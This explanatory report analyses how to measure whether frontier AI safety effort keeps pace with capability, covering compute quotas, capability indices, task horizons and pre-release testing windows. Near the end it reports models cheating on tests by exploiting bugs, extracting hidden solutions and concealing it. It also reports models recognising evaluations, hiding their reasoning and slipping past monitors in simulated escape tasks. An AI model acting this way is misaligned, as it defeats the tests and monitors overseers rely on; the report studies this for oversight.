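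*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in August 2026, sets out several ways for the US government to slow the development of the most advanced models, including ceilings on risk. One is a law dividing up companies' compute. It could require them, for example, to spend at least 70 percent on outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities research. Safety would then take at least five-sixths of research compute, compared with about one-seventeenth at Anthropic in July 2026.

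The safety minimum would begin at around 5 percent, low enough that the regulator could tolerate a company using all of it for capabilities work disguised as safety work. It would rise to about 25 percent once the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress without too much capabilities progress. Only published work would count towards the minimum, and Anthropic's safety research would probably fall just short of even the starting figure.

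Publication is the main enforcement mechanism. AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to separate safety from capabilities research, since the company knows much more than they do and most projects will mix the two. Auditors would therefore check that a company had published its results and code instead of judging each project's purpose. A company that used its safety compute to improve its products would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors, which removes most of the temptation to do so.

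The proposal would let companies keep certain code secret with prior approval, such as code that would reveal how they build their models. Researchers could ask outside auditors to allow further redactions. The auditors would have full records of the work and instructions to make sure any capabilities progress became public. A company could also donate compute to outside safety nonprofits.

The group acknowledges that a company may keep its best methods out of any experiment it has to publish, so its safety researchers would study systems unlike the ones it sells. This is a serious objection because some of the most useful safety work involves examining a company's newest model before anyone else can use it. The group's alternative is a minimum that auditors would enforce from inside the company. They would verify that the compute served safety, estimate how much the company gained from any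 capabilities insights, and adjust the minimum accordingly. This would protect secrets better but bring back the problem of distinguishing safety research from capabilities research.

Even with publication, the group assumes that safety compute has some capability spillover. In its projections, spending 25 percent of compute on safety advances capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent directly on capabilities research, so the nominal 5 percent for capabilities has the effect of 10 percent.

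### Customer demand

Safety's share of a developer's total compute falls when customers use more, even if research and safety compute stay the same. Suppose a developer uses 75 units of compute for research, including 4.5 for safety, and 25 for serving customers. If customer use triples to 75 units, safety's share of total compute falls from 4.5 to 3 percent, while its share of research compute stays at 6 percent.

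According to estimates collected by Gan, OpenAI devoted about three-quarters of its compute spending to research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. If safety had kept a constant 6 percent of research compute, its share of total compute would have fallen by a third in one year. At Anthropic, research's share may have risen, since paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026.

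Whether the decline matters depends on which harm one fears, as does the choice between users and compute as a denominator. The decline matters for misuse by customers, but not for a race between capabilities and safety research.

If a company's minimum safety effort is set as a share of its research compute, the minimum does not rise when the company serves more customers. The AI Futures Project's minimum is a share of all compute, so a company that served more customers would have to do more safety research. That is sensible if danger grows with use, but it could require a large safety budget from a company that sells a lot of an old and fairly harmless model.

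### Meeting a target by relabelling

A company that needs a higher safety share can relabel existing research, which is much cheaper than doing new research. This is easier when the safety share is small. A developer that spends 6 percent of its research effort on safety can report 10 percent by reclassifying 4 of the other 94 percentage points, or about one twenty-third of its non-safety research. That raises its reported safety effort by two-thirds. The company can do this without lying outright, by counting borderline work such as instruction training or reliability tests as safety research.

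Relabelling in this way requires some control over the definition, so fixed public definitions help. So does Dean and Larsen's rule that any research that advances capabilities counts as capabilities research. That rule excludes a lot of real safety work, but this is probably still the better error for a regulator, because a company can easily explain safety work it did not get credit for, while outsiders cannot easily discover work that a company has mislabelled in its own favour.

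A quota can also encourage waste. A company can meet a compute minimum by running larger experiments than its researchers need or by repeating experiments, and all of that compute would count as safety effort. Publication discourages this somewhat, because outsiders would see the pointless results. Donating the compute to a nonprofit probably discourages it more, since a nonprofit with its own research to do has no reason to waste it.

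### A constant share of growing compute

When total research effort grows, safety effort grows with it if safety's share stays constant. Gan models a fast-growing developer and assumes that its compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a safety team with a fixed 5 percent share would have four times its original compute after a year.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times the $2.334 billion of a year earlier, EconoTimes reports. If safety research had received a constant 4.4 percent of that expense, its funding would have risen from about $100 million in the first half of 2025 to $390 million in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, when the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute, the same share would have been more than $400 million.

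Safety's share of compute could also have fallen sharply without reducing the safety budget. Anthropic would have had to give safety about 17 percent of its compute to spend $390 million on it in the first half of 2025. A drop from 17 to 4.4 percent in one year would look like a collapse in priorities, but it would have left the safety budget unchanged. There is no public evidence that anything like this happened, since the company has published a figure for only one week.

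If research compute rises from 100 to 400 units and safety keeps 6 percent, safety research grows from 6 units to 24 while other research grows from 94 to 376. Safety researchers can run four times as many experiments, but so can the researchers whose work they are trying to keep up with. Some safety problems have a fixed size, such as finding a reliable way to detect whether a model is lying, and all 18 extra units help solve them. But where each advance in capabilities creates new things to test, safety researchers may need all 18 just to keep up.

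## Safety effort relative to model capability

Safety's share of compute shows how a developer divides its resources but not what the rest of its research achieves. Two developers could each give safety 6 percent of their research compute while one built a model that works alone for days and the other made minor fixes to an old model. Judging whether safety keeps pace with the models requires dividing safety effort by a measure of model capability. The main measures are the compute used to train the model, its score on a capability index, and its task horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate.

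### How each denominator works

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Outsiders estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. For many of the best recent models, it is around 10²⁶ operations.

Epoch AI builds its capability index from 41 benchmarks. Most models have taken only some of them, and four results are enough for a score. Epoch works out how hard each benchmark is by comparing models that took several. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, sets out the formula:

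score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, a model two units above it scores 88 percent, and a model one unit below it scores 27 percent. Epoch chooses all the values of C, D and α together so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. It then adjusts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) gets 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) gets 150.

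METR introduced the task horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's chance of success falls as the human time t gets longer, and METR fits this chance with the curve σ(α(log h − log t)). When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026.

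### Three answers for the invented developer

The invented developer raised its safety compute from 5 to 12 units in a year. Suppose its best model's training compute rose from 5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations over the same year, its score on the index from 150 to 165, and its horizon from 4 to 32 hours.

| Denominator | Start of year | End of year | Safety units per unit of denominator, start | Safety units per unit of denominator, end | Change |
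|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (10²⁵ operations) | 5 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.2 | × 1.2 |
| Capability index (points) | 150 | 165 | 0.033 | 0.073 | × 2.2 |
| Task horizon (hours) | 4 | 32 | 1.25 | 0.375 | × 0.3 |

Safety effort more than doubled relative to the index, rose slightly relative to training compute, and fell by 70 percent relative to the horizon. All three figures are for the same company in the same year, so the result depends on the choice of denominator.

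The index and the horizon measure the same progress. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, a 15-point gain matches three doublings, which turn 4 hours into 32. A gain of that size is also realistic. In September 2026, thirteen months after GPT-5, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164.

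### The arbitrary zero

Safety effort per index point rose in the table only because of where Epoch put the zero of its scale. Lewis compares such scales to temperature in Celsius, where steps of one degree are all the same size, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C because 0°C does not mean the absence of heat. Similarly, a score of zero on Epoch's index does not mean the absence of capability. Lewis notes that GPT-5 scored 2.7 before Epoch changed the scale and 150 after.

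Suppose Epoch subtracted 142 from every score, which would put OpenAI's o1 model from December 2024 near zero. The models would be no better or worse, but the invented developer's score would now go from 8 to 23, and its safety effort per point would fall by a sixth, from 0.63 to 0.52, instead of more than doubling. Subtracting any number from 140 to 149 turns the rise into a fall, and no fact about the models favours one of these numbers over another, or over zero. Dividing safety effort by the index therefore has no meaning, and Epoch warns that absolute values on its scale are meaningless.

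Differences between scores are more useful, since moving the zero doesn't affect them. The invented developer's effort grew 2.4-fold while its index rose 15 points, so effort doubled about every 12 points. This rate still depends on Epoch's assumption that a gain from 100 to 110 is as large as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that this assumption comes from the choice of σ, and that other S-shaped curves fit benchmark data just as well but space the models differently. He concedes that the choice matters little for the broad trend, though it can change the gap between two neighbouring models.

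### What an hour of horizon means

A model with a horizon of zero hours can do nothing on the test, so dividing by the horizon is at least meaningful. But hours do not measure difficulty evenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A developer whose models crossed the first range would seem to let safety fall behind faster than one whose models crossed the second, even if its models had made less real progress.

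Effort per hour of horizon also depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, had one of 719 minutes. If safety effort had not changed between the two releases, effort per hour would have fallen by 59 percent. The 80 percent horizon grew by only about 40 percent, so effort per hour would have fallen by 29 percent on that measure.

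Lewis uses the same two models to argue that the horizon can't directly measure capability. If it did, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which seems absurd. He suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so equal steps in ability multiply the hours. This is a good reason not to treat the horizon as a measure of intelligence, but it is less of a problem for measuring safety effort, because safety staff have to deal with what the model does, and 32 hours' worth of work takes longer to check than 4 hours' worth.

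The trend in effort per hour is also more reliable than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while their doubling time moved by less than 10 percent. If every horizon were really 2.3 times longer, the invented developer's ratio would fall from 0.54 to 0.16 instead of from 1.25 to 0.375, which is still a 70 percent drop. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

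### Required effort as a power of capability

Dividing effort by capability involves a hidden assumption, namely that twice the capability calls for twice the effort. It is better to state the assumption and let it vary. Suppose that required effort R grows as capability C raised to some power b:

R = kCᵇ

Here k is a constant. Doubling capability multiplies required effort by 2ᵇ, so required effort doubles if b is 1, rises by 41 percent if b is ½, and quadruples if b is 2. If actual effort grows by a factor a while capability grows by a factor c, the coverage ratio changes by a factor of a/cᵇ. The ratio holds steady when a = cᵇ, or equivalently ln a = b ln c. So effort keeps pace only if it goes through at least b doublings for every doubling of capability.

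Now let C be the invented developer's task horizon, which grew eightfold. Required effort was 4 units at the start of the year, and actual effort was 12 units at the end.

| b | Growth in required effort | Required effort at end of year | Coverage ratio at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 0.33 | × 2 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 0.42 | × 2.4 | 9.6 | 1.25 |
| 0.86 | × 6 | 24 | 0.5 |
| 1 | × 8 | 32 | 0.375 |
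| 1.5 | × 23 | 91 | 0.13 |

The coverage ratio began the year at 1.25, so the developer keeps pace only if b is 0.42 or less. In the two versions of the original example, b is about 0.33 and 0.86.

The same formula determines whether a constant share of compute is enough to maintain the coverage ratio. If total compute grows fourfold a year, safety compute at a fixed share also grows fourfold, or two doublings. If the horizon grows eightfold over the same year, or three doublings, the fixed share is enough only if b is at most two-thirds. If b is higher, safety's share must rise every year.

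An observer can use the index as C after converting it to 2 raised to the power of (points ÷ 5), which grows roughly in proportion to the horizon because 5 points go with about one doubling. Moving the zero of the index multiplies every converted value by the same constant, which cancels in a comparison of two years. The value of b depends on the capability measure used. In the invented year, training compute doubled once while the horizon doubled three times, so a b of ⅓ for the horizon is equivalent to a b of 1 for training compute.

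### Why nobody knows b

Estimating b requires knowing how much safety effort kept risk at the same level for several models of different capability. No developer appears to have published these data. The available arguments conflict, partly because safety effort includes very different kinds of work.

For problems of a fixed size, such as finding a reliable way to detect lies, b is near 0. For checking what a model has done, b is probably nearer to 1, because a longer task leaves a longer record. It could exceed 1 if a model that works for longer also finds more ways to hide a mistake, so that every hour of its work needs closer checking. Building new tests is also expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to time its tasks, and Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

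AI can also do some of the safety work, which would reduce the human effort required. But it may help safety researchers less than other researchers. In November 2026, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models have improved most in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. If capability research has more of these checkable problems than safety research, AI assistance increases capability faster than it increases safety effort.

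### Jumps at a threshold

The safety effort a model requires may not change smoothly with its capability. Some developers publish safety frameworks in which they name, in advance, capabilities that would be intolerably dangerous without enough safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test a model for this capability, a developer can have novices simulate the key steps, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates.

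Suppose that 10 of 100 novices succeed without any model and 11 of 100 succeed with this year's model. The developer has little to guard against. If 40 of 100 succeed with next year's model, the developer needs classifiers on customer traffic, stronger protection against theft of the model, and staff who respond to alerts at night. The required effort could multiply even if the model's index score rose by only a few points.

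Such a jump is hard to tell from a high value of b. Suppose b is 0.33, so an eightfold rise in the horizon takes the invented developer's ordinary required effort from 4 units to 8, and new weapons safeguards require another 16. The total of 24 units is the same as on a smooth curve with a b of 0.86. If the horizon grows eightfold again the next year, required effort rises to 144 units on the smooth curve, but to only 32 with the jump if the safeguards still require 16. A company that mistook the jump for the curve would plan for more than four times the effort it needed, and one that made the opposite mistake would plan for less than a quarter of what it needed.

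Experts with inside access can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

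### How fast capability has grown

Capability growth is much easier to measure than b. The top score on Epoch AI's index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, and METR's task horizon began to grow about 40 percent faster that October. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks.

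Lewis suspects that some of this acceleration comes from the tests. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do, and most of them cover the mathematics, coding and reasoning that the new models are best at. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the horizon begins to grow faster at about the point where models move from the first set to the second. Lewis calls his explanation far from conclusive, but it is a good reason not to treat the agreement between the index and the horizon as strong evidence, since their tests may both be distorting the results.

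A later estimate covers only Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Almost all of that earlier period came after Epoch's 2024 acceleration, so the new speed-up comes on top of it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The index's arbitrary zero does not affect these figures, because they compare slopes.

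The estimate is still uncertain. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, which could mean that the company's earlier scores were too low or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work.

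If the estimate is right, it affects how much safety effort Anthropic needs whenever b is above 0. When capability doubles twice as often, effort has to double twice as often to keep pace. Suppose the horizon had been growing eightfold a year (three doublings) and now grows 64-fold (six doublings). With a b of ½, safety effort would have to grow eightfold a year instead of 2.8-fold. At a company whose compute grows fourfold a year, safety's share of compute would then have to double every year.

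METR's staff tentatively attribute about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, and are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. They also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before they had reached any conclusion. As a result, there is an outside estimate of Anthropic's capability growth, but only the company's own estimate of its safety effort. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in September, during the assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Slower capability growth would raise the coverage ratio, as would faster growth in safety effort.

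### Why training compute is a poor proxy

Training compute is an attractive denominator because it has a true zero and an auditor can check it. It was a reasonable stand-in for capability while developers improved their models mainly by making them larger. Developers also improve models through better algorithms, data and training methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this algorithmic progress and defines it by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability. If a new method halves the compute needed, the developer can train an equally capable model with half the compute or a better one with the same compute.

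Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent capability growth. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but research compute is also used for the many experiments that lead to better algorithms.

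OpenAI's models also show that capability can rise while training compute falls. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier, but it scored 150 on the index against 137. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, that gain corresponds to a horizon about six times as long. A developer that divided its safety effort by training compute would have reported more relative effort for GPT-5, even if its safety staff had done the same work on both models.

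Adjusting for algorithmic progress reverses the invented developer's result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which introduced Epoch's index, estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. The developer also doubled its training compute, so its new model was equivalent to one trained with twelve times as much compute at the old efficiency. Safety effort per unit of this adjusted compute fell from 1.0 to 0.2, whereas it rose from 1.0 to 1.2 without the adjustment. But researchers infer the adjustment from how well models perform, so an auditor can no longer count the denominator.

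Kaplan was responding to another proposal, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to measure capability by pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Developers would set common limits on loss and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could make a model much more dangerous without changing its pretraining loss. Making each advance conditional on a safety milestone is closer to a coverage ratio than to any ratio in the table, because it starts from what safety requires.

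### The falling cost of capability

The cost of running models has fallen even faster than training compute efficiency has improved. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering questions on a PhD-level science test with 75 percent accuracy cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop and much faster than the average. The rate varies widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold for another.

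Because of these price falls, a company's budget is a poor guide to how much AI it runs. A developer that quadruples the compute it uses to run models, while the cost of last year's performance falls 13-fold, can do 52 times as much work at last year's level. If safety compute also quadruples, its share stays the same, but safety staff have 52 times as much work to monitor. Lower prices also help safety, because a classifier of a given accuracy becomes cheaper to run. But researchers who have to study the newest and most expensive model save less, and cheap models give more people access to last year's dangerous capabilities.

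### Saturated benchmarks and unreleased models

A capability score also becomes a poor denominator when it stops rising as models improve. MMLU, a set of questions on subjects from law to genetics, was a standard benchmark for years. Lee reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on it in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 percent, and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent in 2025. Scores can't rise much above 93 percent, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. If safety effort doubled while the score went from 90 to 91 percent, effort per point would almost double, however much more capable the model had become. Benchmarks usually saturate in this way within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. An index of many benchmarks lasts longer, but only if its makers keep adding harder benchmarks.

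The task horizon becomes imprecise rather than levelling off, because METR can measure it only if some tasks are too hard for the model. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from about 5 hours to 66. Twelve units of safety effort would therefore give 1.0 units per hour at the central estimate, and between 0.18 and 2.3 across the interval. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 hours or 20. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reports a January prediction that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with anything below 15 hours unlikely. The estimate for Opus 4.6 reached half the predicted figure in February.

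METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still found capabilities getting harder to measure. High scores on well-specified tasks also may not carry over to ordinary work. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, none met its standard for employees, not even the two at the top of its index. A denominator built from benchmarks could therefore overstate how useful a model is while still understating how well it writes software for a cyberattack, where a computer can easily check whether the attack worked.

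Public scores also leave out models that developers have not released. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from a graph that the model scored about 161 on the company's internal index, against about 153 for Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. An outsider who measured safety effort against the best generally available model would have missed the jump and overestimated how well safety was keeping pace.

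The size of the jump is disputed. Anthropic found that its index rose 1.86 times as fast as before if the change began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. Forecasting AI Futures used the higher figure to extrapolate a horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview. Converting the 8-point gain directly, at 5 points per doubling, gives about 36 hours. Internal scores don't use the same scale as Epoch's, so both estimates are rough.

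Which model belongs in the denominator depends on the harm. For misuse by customers, it is the most capable model that customers can use. For theft, or for AI that escapes its developer's control, it is the most capable model the developer has, even if only its own staff use it. Safety staff may work on that model months before anyone outside can measure its capability. Dividing their effort by the public model's capability would then compare work on one model with the capability of another.

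## Testing time relative to what must be tested

Safety staff do much of their work on a new model in the weeks before its release, when the developer tests it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. The total testing time per year and the average testing time per release can easily move in opposite directions.

### What pre-release testing involves

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published safety policies of twelve companies. Nine specify when or how often the company will test its models, typically during training, before release and afterwards. Seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities, which takes much longer than running a test once because testers try different prompts, tools and extra training until they are confident that a low score reflects a real limit.

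Developers publish many of the test results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers safeguards against misuse, user wellbeing, honesty and dangerous capabilities. It also includes an alignment assessment, in which testers look for sabotage and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly).

Outsiders do some of the testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists GPT-5's outside testers, including US and UK government institutes, which studied cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and a team from Microsoft. At least one outside tester had a version of the model without safety filters or training to refuse, which gives a better idea of what the model can do if its safeguards fail.

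### Total days and days per release

An observer can measure testing by the days each release gets, the hours of testing in a year, the number of tests, or their cost compared with the cost of training. Suppose a developer releases two models a year and tests each for 90 days, or 180 days in total. Later it releases twenty models a year and tests each for 15 days, or 300 days in total. Total testing has risen by two-thirds, but testing per release has fallen to a sixth of what it was. To give all twenty releases 90 days, the developer would need 1,800 days of testing a year, or about five teams working in parallel all year.

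The length of a testing period in days does not account for the number of testers. Two people working on a model for 90 days and twelve people working on it for 15 days both put in 180 person-days. The larger team can run just as many tests, but it has less time to follow up a strange result with a new experiment. The number of tests is an even cruder measure, because a thousand multiple-choice questions marked by a computer in minutes count for more than one trial in which novices spend weeks attempting laboratory work.

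### Testers' accounts

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had drastically shortened its safety testing. GPT-4's testers had six months, while testers of the new o3 model had only days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) adds that the newspaper spoke to eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, and that GPT-4's testers found some worrying capabilities only after two months. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) repeats the main claim. All three outlets relied on the *Financial Times* report, so they add no independent evidence.

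OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI had run some of its most demanding misuse tests, which involve extra training on specialised data, only on older, less capable models. A company could skip such tests on a new model however many days it allowed for testing.

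The complaints had spread by July 2026. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they had far less time with new models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Larger tests used more and more compute, and researchers often shared a single connection to the model with capped usage. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, wanted to build a harder hacking test around unpublished software flaws. The flaws would have cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a test with 50 of them would have cost $2.5 million to $5 million before anyone ran it.

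These testers stand to gain from longer windows and bigger budgets, but they have a reason to keep quiet, because companies give them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side".

### Dates in system cards

System cards and testers' reports sometimes give testing dates. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 to compile these dates and checked some of the entries by hand. The table covers the models for which the list gives a duration.

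| Model | Release | Outside testers | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Invited experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before release |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Unnamed groups | "a number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Invited experts | About 2.5 months before release |
| o1-mini, o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 12 days, 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
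| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
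| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The early rows measure something different from the later ones, which makes the apparent fall in testing time from months to days hard to interpret. GPT-4's seven months are counted from when OpenAI began looking for experts, and GPT-4o's 2.5 months from when the first expert saw an unfinished model. Possibly no expert worked for the whole of either period.

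Comparing rows with the same tester is safer. METR's time rose from about a week in late 2024 and early 2025 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had at least 15 days to test o3, but testers of that model told the *Financial Times* they had only days, so different testers of the same model probably had very different amounts of time. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from about a week to three working days, but over only three releases. Many other models had outside testers who published no dates. The table therefore can't establish an industry trend, though the 2026 entries are consistent with what testers told Axios.

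Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most testing methods and serious risks. METR's three weeks on GPT-5 were three-quarters of that minimum, and the UK institute's three days on Opus 4.6 were 15 percent of it. The comparison understates total testing time, since the developers' own staff also test the models, often for longer.

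Measuring days per release also misses testing that isn't tied to a release. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine evaluation reports on individual models in 2025 but only two in 2026, up to September. Meanwhile, METR had begun longer assessments of whole companies, such as its study of Anthropic. Anyone who counted only model evaluations would conclude that METR was doing much less.

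### Why a test hour may tell less

As task horizons grow, testers need longer tasks to find a model's limits, and longer tasks take longer to run. A 15-day window has 360 hours, enough for 2,160 ten-minute attempts run one after another but only 30 twelve-hour attempts. The standard error of a measured success rate p over n attempts is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the measured rate is 50 percent, the standard error is about 1 percentage point with 2,160 attempts and 9 points with 30, so after 30 attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 68 percent. Testers can avoid this by running many attempts at once, but only if the developer doesn't cap their use of the model.

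Models can also cheat on tests. METR (2026) tried to measure the task horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. Its horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating, and METR trusted neither figure. The testing still had some value, since a high rate of cheating is itself a warning, but it did not produce a reliable estimate of the model's task horizon.

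A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the release. The model seemed aware of being tested so often that Apollo would have needed new experiments to learn much about its behaviour. Apollo expected these to take a long time, so it gave no formal assessment. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the system card, criticises Anthropic for treating this as a footnote. The criticism is fair, because Apollo did not clear the model.

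The same critique describes a test that had become too easy. With one experimental set-up, Opus 4.6 made a piece of code run 427 times faster; the threshold was 100 times. Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether the model could do AI research on its own, a question that another month of running the old test would not have helped answer.

Testers also learn a lot from a model's written reasoning, which can reveal why it did something. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, used the UK institute's pre-release tests to track how easily a monitor, usually another AI model, can catch a model misbehaving. They found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly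 solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did.

If a model shows no reasoning, testers have to infer its motives by changing the situation and seeing whether its behaviour changes. That takes many runs, whereas one transcript might once have been enough.

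### When testing creates risk

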